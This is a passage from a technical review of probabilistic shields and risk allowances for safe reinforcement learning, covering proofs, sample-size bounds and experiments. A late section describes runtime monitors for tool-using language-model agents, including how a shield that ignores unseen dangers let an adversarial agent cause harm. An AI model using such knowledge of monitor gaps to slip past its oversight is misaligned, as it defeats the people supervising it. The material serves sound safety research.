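Testing single actions is enough to guarantee safety over a whole episode if the designer allows no risk. Heck and colleagues restate a result by Alshiekh and colleagues for this case. If a shield permits only actions that keep the minimal risk at 0, no agent can cause a violation, and every policy that is already safe can run unchanged.

If every permitted action has an extra risk of 0, the extra risks add up to 0 over any number of steps. A policy that has any chance of taking an action with a positive extra risk has a total above 0 and is therefore not safe, so the shield doesn't block any safe policy.

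The test P_S(s,a) > λ can't express this rule, because no probability exceeds 1. The designer has to permit actions with P_S(s,a) = 1 instead. This works best when the requirement is to avoid something, since otherwise an agent could wait forever and still pass the test.

If some risk is unavoidable, a shield that permits only the safest actions keeps the risk of the run at R(s₀), the lowest possible value, which may be much lower than the designer requires. At the hundred crossings, the shield forbids all quick actions even if the designer would accept a 2% risk.

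### Why no shield can permit every safe policy

The designer wants a shield that keeps every agent's probability of a violation over the whole episode at or below a chosen bound p. The shield should also leave an agent alone if its policy already respects the bound. Heck and colleagues prove that for any p strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in some models.

The proof uses a fork where the agent's direction is random. Suppose a road closure sends the car to junction A or junction B, each with probability 0.5. At either junction, the car can drive carefully, which carries no risk, or recklessly, which will certainly cause a crash. The episode bound is 0.5.

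A car that is reckless only at A or only at B has a total risk of 50%, which is within the bound. A car that is reckless at both is certain to crash, so the shield has to stop it at one of them. If the shield stops it at A, the car has so far behaved exactly like one that is reckless only at A. The shield cannot distinguish the two, so it also blocks the car that is reckless only at A, even though that car's policy is safe. The same argument applies at B.

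The episode bound covers all the ways a run could have gone, but the shield observes only the current run. The shield therefore needs an assumption about what the agent would have done at the other junction. Heck and colleagues extend the proof from 0.5 to every other bound between 0 and 1 by adding a chance step before the fork.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

One possible assumption is that the agent would have chosen the safest actions everywhere else. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues adds up the extra risks along the observed run, multiplying each by the probability of reaching that point:

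incurred risk = Σ Pr(run up to step k) · e(s_k, a_k)

The shield permits an action as long as the incurred risk, including that of the new action, is at most p − R(s₀). Once the incurred risk reaches that limit, the shield permits only the safest actions. If the agent chooses at random, the shield uses the average extra risk over the agent's possible choices, so it needs the agent's probabilities as well as the action picked.

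At the hundred crossings with p = 0.02, the first quick crossing adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. A third would bring the total to about 0.0297, so the shield blocks it. Blocking it is correct because the only chance event is a crash, which ends the run. But at the fork, being reckless at A adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and being reckless at B adds the same. Each is just within the bound, so the optimistic shield permits both, and a car that is reckless at both always crashes.

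The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have done the most dangerous thing everywhere else. It starts from the highest risk that any policy could cause and tracks how far the agent's choices have reduced it. At the hundred crossings, the highest possible risk starts at 63%. It falls to 1.99% if the car takes the first 98 crossings slowly, and the shield permits quick crossings only after that. At the fork, the shield permits only careful driving.

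The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through. The pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the bound but blocks many safe policies. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to presuming the agent innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to the reverse.

### Building a shield from logged behaviour

Between these extremes, the designer can decide in advance where the agent may take risks. At the fork, a shield could permit recklessness at A and forbid it at B, or the other way round. It could also permit it with probability 0.3 at A and 0.7 at B. Each of these shields keeps the risk within the bound, and none can permit any further policy without breaking it. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but have no general algorithm for computing one. Instead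 they build shields step by step from records of what an agent has done:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest action in every state.
2. Take an entry from the log, which consists of a run up to some point and the agent's next choice.
3. Add this choice to the permitted ones, along with the earlier choices that led to it.
4. Compute the highest risk that any agent could now cause, using the most dangerous permitted choices where the log has added some and the safest actions elsewhere.
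5. Keep the addition if this risk is at most p. Otherwise undo it.
6. Continue with the next entry.

If the first entry at the fork is "reckless at A", the highest risk becomes 0.5, and the shield keeps the entry. Adding "reckless at B" would raise the risk to 1, so the shield rejects it. If the entries came in the opposite order, the shield would keep "reckless at B" and reject "reckless at A". An unimportant choice early in the log can therefore raise the risk enough that the shield rejects a more useful one later.

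Step 4 averages over chance events and takes the maximum over the agent's own choices. At the hundred crossings, a shield that already permits quick driving at crossings 1 and 2 can therefore also permit it at crossings 50 and 60 for a car that took the first 49 slowly. The highest risk stays at 1.99%, because no car can drive quickly at all four crossings under these rules. However, each combination has to appear in the log before the shield can permit it, and there are 4,950 ways to choose two crossings out of 100.

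If no log is available, the shield can build one while the agent runs. This online version keeps the agent within the bound from the start by permitting only the safest actions in the first run. After each run, it processes the choices it blocked and, in future runs, permits those that fit within the bound.

Heck and colleagues also prove that the shield must not change during a run. Suppose the car arrives at A and the shield immediately adds "reckless at A" because the resulting risk is only 0.5. If the car had arrived at B, the shield would have added "reckless at B" for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but a car that is reckless at both junctions crashes every time.

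A simpler variant ignores the earlier part of the run and attaches each permitted choice to a state. It needs fewer log entries and usually less memory, because one entry covers every run that passes through the state. But it can't permit a second risk only for agents that declined the first.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four models with between 15 and about 87,000 states. The models were the slippery grid mentioned earlier, two drone delivery tasks, and the power-management task, in which the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. For each model they used the greedy agent, a timid agent trained with modified rewards to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acts at random. They built the offline shields from a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

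In the power-management task, the greedy agent causes a violation with probability 0.479 if nothing restricts it. The table gives the probability of a violation under each shield and, in brackets, the share of the agent's actions that the shield permits:

| Shield | Bound 0.01 | Bound 0.05 | Bound 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) |
| Safest actions only | 0.000 (77.1%) | 0.000 (77.1%) | 0.000 (77.1%) |
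| Offline shield | 0.010 (79.2%) | 0.050 (84.8%) | 0.097 (90.8%) |
| Online shield | 0.010 (79.0%) | 0.047 (83.9%) | 0.062 (87.0%) |
| Offline shield, by state only | 0.009 (79.4%) | 0.044 (84.4%) | 0.155 (92.4%) |

At a bound of 0.05, the additive rule leaves the risk at 0.479, almost ten times the limit, while the offline shield reduces it to 0.050. The offline shield also permits more than the shield that allows only the safest actions, but by less than eight percentage points. At a bound of 0.2, the offline shield's risk is only about half the limit. The version that decides by state does better at this bound, probably because it generalises from fewer entries.

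The gain is larger in the bigger drone task, where the unrestricted greedy agent has a risk of 0.912. At a bound of 0.2, the shield that allows only the safest actions permits 16% of the agent's choices, and the offline shield permits 74% with a risk of 0.200. The additive rule does better here, permitting 92% with a risk of 0.139. But in the smaller drone task at the same bound, it permits every choice and the risk is 0.240, so the rule doesn't guarantee in advance that the risk will stay within the bound.

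The pessimistic shield allowed almost only the safest actions. The optimistic shield blocked few actions and often exceeded the bound. In the larger drone task, its risk was 0.586 with a bound of 0.2.

Heck and colleagues calculated these results with a model checker for most shields, but estimated them for the online and optimistic shields from simulated runs of 50 steps. They repeated the estimates three times, with at least 20,000 runs each time. Because the methods differ, small differences between the offline and online shields mean little.

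The share of permitted actions is also an indirect measure of usefulness, since a few blocked actions may be the ones that earn most of the reward. The offline shields had an advantage because they were tested on the same agents that produced their logs, and those agents had finished learning. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its behaviour, so it would often reach situations the log does not cover.

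The computation is practical on models of this size. With the greedy agent and a bound of 0.2, the online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 3,000 for the additive rule. It needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, while the additive rule needed less than 14. The shield slows down on longer runs, and in the smaller drone task its speed fell from 2,200 decisions per second with runs of 10 steps to 300 with runs of 200.

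A more serious limitation is that the method assumes full knowledge of the MDP. Heck and colleagues expect it to work with a smaller model containing only the safety-relevant facts, but they leave this for future work. Without such a model, the method can't handle a game like Pac-Man.

### Giving the agent a risk allowance

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put the missing information into the state. Each state becomes a pair (s,q), where q is the highest risk that the agent may still take from there. The run starts with q = p, the episode bound. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also decides what its allowance will be in each possible next state. Two conditions restrict its choice:

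- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most q.
- The allowance in each next state is at least the minimal risk there.

In a bad state, the minimal risk is 1, so the agent has to assign an allowance of 1 to a crash. A quick crossing therefore uses up 0.01 × 1 of the allowance. Starting with q = 0.02, the allowance q′ after a successful quick crossing has to satisfy

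0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × q′ ≤ 0.02

so q′ is at most 0.0101. A second quick crossing leaves about 0.0001. A third would need at least 0.01, so the car can no longer afford it. Slow crossings cost nothing, so the car can save its two quick ones for the places where they earn the most.

The method also permits random mixtures of actions. The car could use the remaining 0.0001 of risk to take one more quick crossing with a probability of about 1%, which would bring its total risk to exactly 2%.

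At the fork, the agent has to divide its allowance before chance sends it to A or B. With p = 0.5, it can assign 1 to A and 0 to B, or 0 to A and 1 to B, but it can't assign 1 to both. The method doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues because their shields have to assess an agent from its actions alone, whereas here the agent commits in advance to how much risk it will take in each case. However, one can't simply add the method to a finished agent, because the agent has to learn how to use its allowance.

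### What the allowance guarantees

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions according to the present state and allowance keeps the risk of a violation over the whole run within p. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The risk within zero steps is 0 in any safe state, so it is at most the current allowance, q. Suppose the risk within n steps is at most the allowance in every state. The risk within n + 1 steps is the average of the risks from the next states, which is at most the average of their allowances, which is at most q by the first condition. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps. It does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so it also holds during training.

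The second condition ensures that the agent always has a permitted action, because the safest action is permitted whenever the agent's allowance is at least the minimal risk. In practice, the checker uses an upper bound on the minimal risk. In every state, at least one action must keep the expected bound at the next state no higher than the current bound. Otherwise, the agent could reach a state where no action is permitted.

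By a further theorem, if the minimal risks are exact, the best policy with allowances earns as much reward as the best policy of any kind whose risk is at most p. When each allowance is set to any such policy's actual risk from that point on, the allowances satisfy both conditions, so the method permits the policy. If only upper bounds on the minimal risks are known, the best achievable reward approaches the same value as the bounds tighten, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p.

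### Experiments with the allowance

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They compared PPO with allowances to ordinary PPO and to two methods that learn from experience to respect a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty for violations during training, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update.

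| Environment | States | Episode bound |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 |
| Grid with bombs, two versions | 81 and 900 | 0.05 |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | about 100,000 | 0.01 |

In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running out, but should rarely use the fast setting for more than half of the 40 steps. On the grids, the agent moves in a random direction with probability 4% or 10%, so walking next to a bomb or lava is risky. The Pac-Man model leaves out the coins, which shows that the method works with a reduced safety model.

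The agents with allowances stayed within the episode bound throughout training in every environment. On the grids with bombs and bridges, they reached a reward close to the maximum of 1. They usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO. The gap was much larger in the bridge tasks, where ordinary PPO immediately took the short route past the lava, while they had to discover the longer, safer one.

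PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint but did not maximise the reward in any environment. This comparison favours the allowance method, because it received the exact probabilities of the dangers and the other two had to learn them. Very low bounds also make learning from experience difficult. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with a bound of 0.5 and three training runs per method. CPO then found the best policy in media streaming and the simpler bomb grid, though much more slowly, while PPO-Lagrangian still failed. In the harder grids, neither converged within a million steps.

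### What the allowance costs

The allowance makes the learning problem larger because it is a continuous number. Each original state becomes infinitely many, and the agent has to choose several numbers in addition to its action. In the driving model, the agent would have to set up to nine allowances every tenth of a second, one for each combination of the other road users' movements, which might make learning difficult. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that the larger problem may slow convergence, and they needed a special encoding so that a neural network could output the permitted mixtures of actions. Their environments are all smaller than the driving model.

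The paper reports no constraint violations during training, which means that the probability of hitting a bomb never exceeds the episode bound, though the agent can still hit one. The simpler bomb grid has a bound of 5%, and training lasts 25,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so there are at least 250 episodes. An agent with a 5% risk in each of 250 episodes would hit a bomb 12 or 13 times on average. To choose p for a robot that trains in the real world, the designer would have to divide the acceptable number of accidents by the number of training episodes.

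Finally, the checker has to know the transition probabilities of the safety model to calculate the minimal risks and the cost of each action. If a quick crossing really causes a crash with probability 0.03 and the model says 0.01, the car will still take two of them, and its risk will be almost 6% instead of 2%. (The next section deals with probabilities that are only estimates.)

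## When the transition probabilities are only estimated

A model checker's results are correct for the model it receives, whether or not that model matches the world. If the model understates the risk of one action, every success probability that depends on that risk is wrong, and running value iteration for longer won't reveal the error. Bouton and colleagues estimated their transition probabilities by judgement, and Jansen and colleagues estimated theirs by counting what the ghosts did.

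### How small errors add up

Suppose that for every state-action pair, the model is wrong by at most 0.0001 about the probability of any group of next states. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) bound the effect of such errors by imagining two runs, one in the model and one in the real world, with the same actions and, as far as possible, the same chance events. The runs diverge with probability at most 0.0001 at each step, so they diverge within 100 steps with probability at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If they don't diverge, they have the same outcome, so the probability of a crash within 100 steps differs by at most 0.01 between the model and the real world.

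An error of 0.01 is a hundred times the risk that a threshold of 0.9999 allows, and the real error can come very close to it. If the model leaves out a crash that happens with probability 0.0001 at every step, the checker computes a success probability of 1, but the true value over 100 steps is 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.990.

Without a step limit, the average number of steps until the outcome is settled replaces the 100. The stalled car from the section on value iteration is hit with probability 0.01 per step and gets clear with probability 0.04, so its risk is 20% and it waits 20 steps on average. If the probability of a hit is really 0.011, the risk is 21.6%. This error of 1.6 percentage points is within the bound of 20 × 0.001, or two percentage points. The trained car in the left turn needed about 28 steps, so keeping its total error below 0.0001 would require an error per step below about 0.0000036.

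The checker looks for the highest success probability, so it favours actions that happened to do well in the data, and sampling errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a state has ten actions, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.01, and the designer has tried each of them 100 times. A given action shows no crashes with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. With a probability of about 99%, at least one of the ten appears to be risk-free, and the fallback policy will choose such an action although it is no safer than the others.

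### How many samples it takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a counted frequency p̂ is likely to be from the true probability p after n independent trials:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²). With ε = 0.001, this is 3.689 / 0.000002, or about 1.8 million trials for a single probability. Each further decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many trials. If a ghost took the left exit in 60 out of 100 cases, the inequality only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is between 0.46 and 0.74.

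Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible p, including values near one half, which need the most trials. Rare events need far fewer. If a crash has probability 0.001, the chance of seeing none in about 3,700 trials is only 2.5%, so a designer who sees none can rule out any higher probability with good confidence. For a probability of 0.0001, this takes about 37,000 trials without a crash.

A model contains many probabilities, and all the estimates should be accurate at the same time. The number of trials needed for each probability grows only with the logarithm of the number of probabilities. Estimating a single probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million trials, while estimating a million of them that closely, with 95% confidence in the whole set, takes about 8.8 million each. The total is large mainly because every state-action pair needs its own trials.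 The driving model has 94 million pairs, so even 1.8 million trials for each would add up to more than 10^14.

Designers avoid this by assuming that many states behave alike. Bouton and colleagues use the same random variation in acceleration everywhere, and Jansen and colleagues pool the ghosts' choices by zone. Pooling makes the statistical error small, but the estimate will still be wrong if a driver behaves differently at night.

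### Intervals instead of single numbers

A model can account for estimation error by giving each transition probability as an interval. Such a model is called an interval MDP, and it represents all the ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie within the intervals. The checker computes the success probability for the worst of these MDPs. Interval MDPs are the most common kind of robust MDP, a model with a set of possible next-state distributions for each state-action pair.

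Suppose a car at a busy crossing speeds up, and three things can happen:

| Next state | Success probability from there | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Stopped halfway | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Crash | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.02 |

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so they can't all be at their lowest or highest values. The checker finds the worst combination like this:

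1. Give every next state the lower end of its interval. Here this uses up 0.93 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.965 and leaves 0.035.
2. Give as much of the rest as possible to the worst next state. The crash can take 0.015 before it reaches its upper limit of 0.02, which leaves 0.020.
3. Continue with the next worst until nothing is left. "Stopped halfway" takes the remaining 0.020 and ends up at 0.05.

The worst-case success probability is 0.93 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.975. The plain estimates give 0.986. If the checker assigns the remaining probability to the best next state first, it gets the best case, 0.992. With λ = 0.98, the action passes on the plain estimates but fails in the worst case.

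Worst-case value iteration applies this update to every state-action pair in every round and otherwise works as before, with V(s) as the maximum over the actions. Each round takes little more time than an ordinary one because each update only sorts a few next states. To compute minimal risk, the checker assigns the spare probability to the riskiest states first.

The result is cautious because it assumes every interval in the model is at its worst end at the same time. A dataset that underestimates the danger in one state will often overestimate it in another, but the worst case does not include these offsetting errors.

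Knowing whether a transition is possible can matter more than knowing its probability precisely, so it is important whether an interval includes 0. At the crosswalk, going in front of the pedestrian succeeds with probability 0.9, and going once the way is clear succeeds with probability 0.999. Suppose the probability that the pedestrian leaves is between 0 and 0.02 per step. In the worst case, the pedestrian never leaves, so waiting achieves nothing and the success probability falls to 0.9. If the lower end is 0.0001 instead, the pedestrian will eventually leave, and the success probability without a step limit is 0.999 again.

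### From samples to a robust shield

The running risk allowance from the previous section requires exact probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use intervals to adapt it to estimated ones. They assume a simulator of at least the safety-relevant part of the model, in which they can try any action in any state as often as they like. They also assume they know either the graph of the MDP (which transitions are possible) or the smallest probability of any possible transition.

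Samples from the simulator alone can't prove that a transition never happens, because one that has not occurred in a thousand trials may just be rare. But if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, and the same next state has followed in all of about 370 trials, then that state's probability is above 0.99 with the required confidence. This rules out any other transition at the same confidence, because its probability would be below 0.01.

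To build the shield, the designer samples every state-action pair and counts the next states. The Clopper-Pearson formula, which is based on the exact distribution of such counts, turns each count into an interval for the transition probability. The designer sets the confidence of each interval high enough that, with 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true values. The agent then trains with an allowance as before, but the average of its next allowances must stay within the current one even for the worst of the distributions that fit the intervals.

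The hundred crossings show the effect. At each crossing, going quickly causes a crash with a true probability of 0.01, and the episode bound is 2%. The designer doesn't know the 0.01 and has to estimate it:

| Data | Interval | Quick crossings allowed by the plain estimate | True risk | Quick crossings allowed by the interval | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crash in 200 trials | 0.0001 to 0.0275 | four | 3.9% | one, with probability 0.73 | 0.7% |
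| 200 crashes in 20,000 trials | 0.0087 to 0.0115 | two | 2.0% | one, and a second with probability 0.75 | 1.7% |

The small dataset isn't particularly unlucky, since about 40% of datasets with 200 trials contain at most one crash. The plain estimate then leads to almost twice the permitted risk, whereas the interval leaves most of the permitted risk unused. With a hundred times as much data, the two methods give nearly the same result.

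The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true MDP, which has a probability of at least 95% over the sampling. In that case, every policy that respects the shield keeps the risk of a violation in a run within the episode bound p, during training as well as afterwards. If p is 1%, the chance of up to 5% that the set misses the true MDP is therefore the larger worry. By Hoeffding's inequality, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only about four times as many samples.

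Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield permits every policy that is safe under every model in the set, provided that the worst-case risks are exact and the safety model includes everything a safe policy needs. As the set shrinks, the best reward under the shield approaches the best reward that a safe policy can earn in the true MDP.

The experiments covered two versions each of media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The comparison agents used the original allowance method, with either the true probabilities or plain estimates. The robust shields met the required level of safety at every sample size for which they could be built. In a version of Pac-Man where his moves sometimes fail, the smallest datasets gave such wide intervals that no shield could satisfy the requirement. Where a shield existed, the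 reward was low with few samples, but with many it came close to the reward obtained using the true probabilities. Plain estimates often gave a high reward even with few samples, but frequently missed the required level of safety with small and moderate datasets.

These results are better evidence that the plain estimates fail than that the robust shields are safe. Each safety figure averages 15 test episodes from each of three training runs, and 45 episodes are too few to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 3%. Several requirements were also lax. The agent had to avoid the bombs with a probability of only 0.5, and the strictest requirement was 0.99. Confidence that the robust shields are safe therefore has to come from the proof.

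The method also needs a lot of data. Even without the coins, Pac-Man has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples per state-action pair requires about 92 million simulated steps for each action. These samples only measure how the simulator behaves. If a company builds a simulator from driving rules, even a billion samples from it will only measure the rules the company put in.

### Learning the probabilities during training

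A robot in a real building can't be placed in an arbitrary state, and collecting the data can cause accidents. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities while the agent trains. They assume that the graph is known and the probabilities don't change, but every run has to start in the initial state.

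The agent uses Q-learning, and the program counts every observed transition. After every 1,000 episodes, it updates the intervals from these counts and has PRISM compute a new shield. The shield permits an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.95. If no action passes, the shield permits those whose worst-case probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest. It keeps no record of risks already taken, so it doesn't limit the risk of a whole run.

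Before any data have been collected, almost every action looks unsafe in the worst case. A robust shield, which assumes the worst case, would block actions merely because they are untried, and this would prevent the agent from collecting data that could show they are harmless. Brorholt and colleagues consider two solutions. The first is an optimistic shield, which assumes the best case. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one permits it until new data raise the lower bound above 20%. The second is to let the agent occasionally ignore the shield. In their standard set-up, 5% of all steps are random choices among all the actions, including blocked ones.

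Over 100 steps, that is five random actions on average, any of which may be dangerous. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had accepted one route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in two of the five the agent missed better ones.

Brorholt and colleagues repeated each of 21 set-ups 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that had the true probabilities from the start. The adaptive shield's drawback is clearest in an environment where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 30.35, but its final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes despite a large penalty for crashing. With a shield that had the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5%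 of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it earned 8.27 and crashed in 3.9%, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

There was no general rule for how often to recompute the shield. The table gives the reward of the final policy and, in brackets, its share of unsafe episodes. In the aircraft task, a plane has to keep its distance from another that changes altitude at random. In the antlion task, an ant has to get around a predator and is more likely to slip towards it the closer it gets.

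| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 (12.9%) | −10.74 (9.7%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | 14.99 (10.5%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 14.72 (7.0%) | 6.06 (4.0%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in the aircraft and antlion tasks, even though they let the shield use the latest data. Each new shield changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt as if its environment had changed, and its reward drops for a while. Early shields are also based on few episodes. They probably keep the agent on whatever route it happened to try first, because that route has the narrowest intervals and so looks safest. Brorholt and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result in the aircraft task, where robust shields did not lead to the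 safest policies.

They also tried single estimates in place of intervals. These proved too cautious, the opposite of what Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found, because the estimator starts with nine imaginary observations of every possible next state. If an action can lead to either safety or disaster and has gone well 100 times out of 100, the estimated risk is still 9/118, or 7.6%, which is above the 5% limit. With these estimates, the agent in the antlion task hardly ever left the area where it started. Using a single estimate can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk, depending on what the designer assumed before seeing any data.

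### Models estimated from the records of language-model agents

The same approach works for software agents built on large language models, which act by calling tools such as "read" or "delete". Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe the state of a file system by four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has obtained confirmation for a change. They estimated the transition probabilities from 4,000 logged episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. Where the log had too few records of an action, they assumed that any outcome the tool can produce might follow. A shield without this assumption gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The robust shield, which used the assumption, prevented this by blocking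 only 4.2% of the state-action pairs. With it, the scripted agent and six set-ups of small Qwen2.5 language models ran 1,050 episodes without an unsafe outcome, while the worst of them was unsafe in 84.7% of its episodes without a shield. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead model how the agent itself tends to act, using 30 recorded runs per task of a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Their monitor stops the agent when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below 0.9. This reduced unsafe runs from 40.6% to 2.6%, but completed tasks also fell from 59.4% to 10.4%. When the monitor warned the agent instead of stopping it, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% of tasks were completed. Thirty runs per task are too few for a formal guarantee, which would have required between 530 and 100,000 even with a permitted error of 0.1.

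### What more samples cannot repair

Intervals cover the error from estimating a fixed probability with too few observations, but they don't help if the probability isn't fixed.

Suppose the state doesn't record whether the road is wet. A certain manoeuvre is harmless on dry days but ends in a crash with probability 0.1 on wet days. If one day in ten is wet, the estimated crash probability converges to 0.01, and with enough data the interval around it becomes arbitrarily narrow. With λ = 0.98, the manoeuvre passes the test every day, including wet days, when the crash probability is ten times the estimate. If the designer collected the data in a dry summer, the estimate is too low even as an average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical bounds don't cover errors from a badly chosen set of states.

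Data can sometimes reveal such a gap. Baheri and Wei check whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the present state and the action are known. When they deleted the fact about confirmation from their model, the check flagged four of the seven state-action pairs with enough data. With the fact included, it flagged none. Passing the check is little evidence that nothing is missing, though, because it looks only one step back and only at situations in the log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits similar models to recorded runs of language-model agents, and its test of fit rejected none of them on seven agent frameworks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the states contain everything relevant to safety.

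A designer can also allow for some dependence on the past by widening the sets of probabilities. Baheri and Wei prove that if the next-state probabilities may vary with the past by a total of η (the differences summed over all next states), the bound on the risk over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. In their file system, the largest variation they measured was 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. If it were real, it would add as much as 0.4 to the bound for a ten-step task, and their limit for the whole task was 0.05.

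Other agents may also change their behaviour. Drivers who notice that the automated car always gives way may start to cut in front of it. Suppose a manoeuvre led to a crash in 200 of 20,000 old observations, but the true probability then rises to 0.05 and the next 1,000 observations contain 50 crashes. The pooled estimate is 0.012, with an interval from about 0.0105 to 0.0135. This interval is narrow because there is so much old data, but it lies far below the true value. If the designer discards the old data, the interval runs from 0.037 to 0.065, which is wider but contains the true value, although the car has already had 50 crashes by then.

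Both robust methods exclude this case. Baheri and Wei assume that the environment responds in the same way whoever is acting, and Brorholt and colleagues assume that it doesn't change. Brorholt and colleagues mention earlier shields that adapt to a changing environment, but these require formulas for how it behaves. Without such formulas, the designer can use a game-based shield, which needs no probabilities for the other drivers but may leave the car without a useful action.

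## Noisy sensors and many other agents

The car has to know exactly which state it is in to look up a success probability. Real sensors measure positions with errors, miss some road users, report others that don't exist, and can't see through buildings. The driving table also covers only one other car and one pedestrian. In the scene-decomposition paper, Bouton and colleagues average table entries over the possible states and split a crowded scene into smaller ones that the table covers.

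### A probability for each possible state

The usual model for an agent that can't observe the state directly is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is an MDP plus the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives every state s a probability b(s). After each action, it uses the transition model to predict the probability of each next state. It then multiplies each predicted probability by the chance that the state would produce the actual reading, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

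In the simulations of Bouton and colleagues, the sensor misses a visible road user 10% of the time and reports one that isn't there 10% of the time. If there is a 10% chance of a car on a visible stretch of road and the sensor reports nothing, the probability of a missed car is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability of a correctly reported empty road is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of a car therefore falls to 0.01 / 0.82, or about 1.2%. If the sensor reports a car, a correct report and a false one each have a probability of 0.09, so the chance of a car rises to 50%. If a building hides the stretch, the sensor's report is equally likely with or without a car, so the chance stays at 10%.

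The simplest way to use a belief is to average the table entries:

P_S(b,a) = Σ b(s) · P_S(s,a)

Suppose "go" succeeds with probability 0.999 if no car is hidden behind the building and 0.30 if one is. The threshold λ is 0.99.

| Chance of a hidden car | Average for "go" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 | permitted |
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.992 | permitted |
| 2% | 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.985 | blocked |
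| 10% | 0.90 × 0.999 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.929 | blocked |

The result changes when the chance that a car is there is about 1.3%, so the belief has to be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. When the chance is 1%, almost nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the case in which a car is there.

### Why the average is too high

Each entry in the table is the success probability of a driver who knows the state at every step. The average is therefore correct for a car that is uncertain now but will know the state from the next step on. Using this average is called the QMDP approximation.

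Suppose a parked van hides a cyclist, who will come out on its left or its right with equal probability. The car can drive up to the van, but will then be too close to stop and must pass on one side. A driver who knows where the cyclist is will pass on the other side, so "drive up" has a success probability of 1 in each state and an average of 1 over both. If the driver can't see the cyclist until after picking a side, the car hits the cyclist half the time, and the true success probability is 0.5.

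The average assumes that the car can use the best plan for each state, but the car has to use the same plan in all the states it can't tell apart. The result can therefore be too high but never too low, so the test may pass an unsafe action. For instance, the 0.30 for "go" with a hidden car includes the cases where the learning car sees the other car at the next step and brakes in time. If the building blocks the view until it is too late, the true value may be 0. The average at a 1% chance is then 0.989, and "go" should have failed.

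The approximation also gives the car no incentive to gather information. Creeping forward to see around the building has no advantage in the formula, which assumes the view will be clear after any action. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that the car doesn't need this incentive at an intersection because it sees more anyway as it moves towards its goal. That seems reasonable for a building on a corner, but less so for a bus driving alongside, which can keep blocking the view.

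### Five networks that track hidden road users

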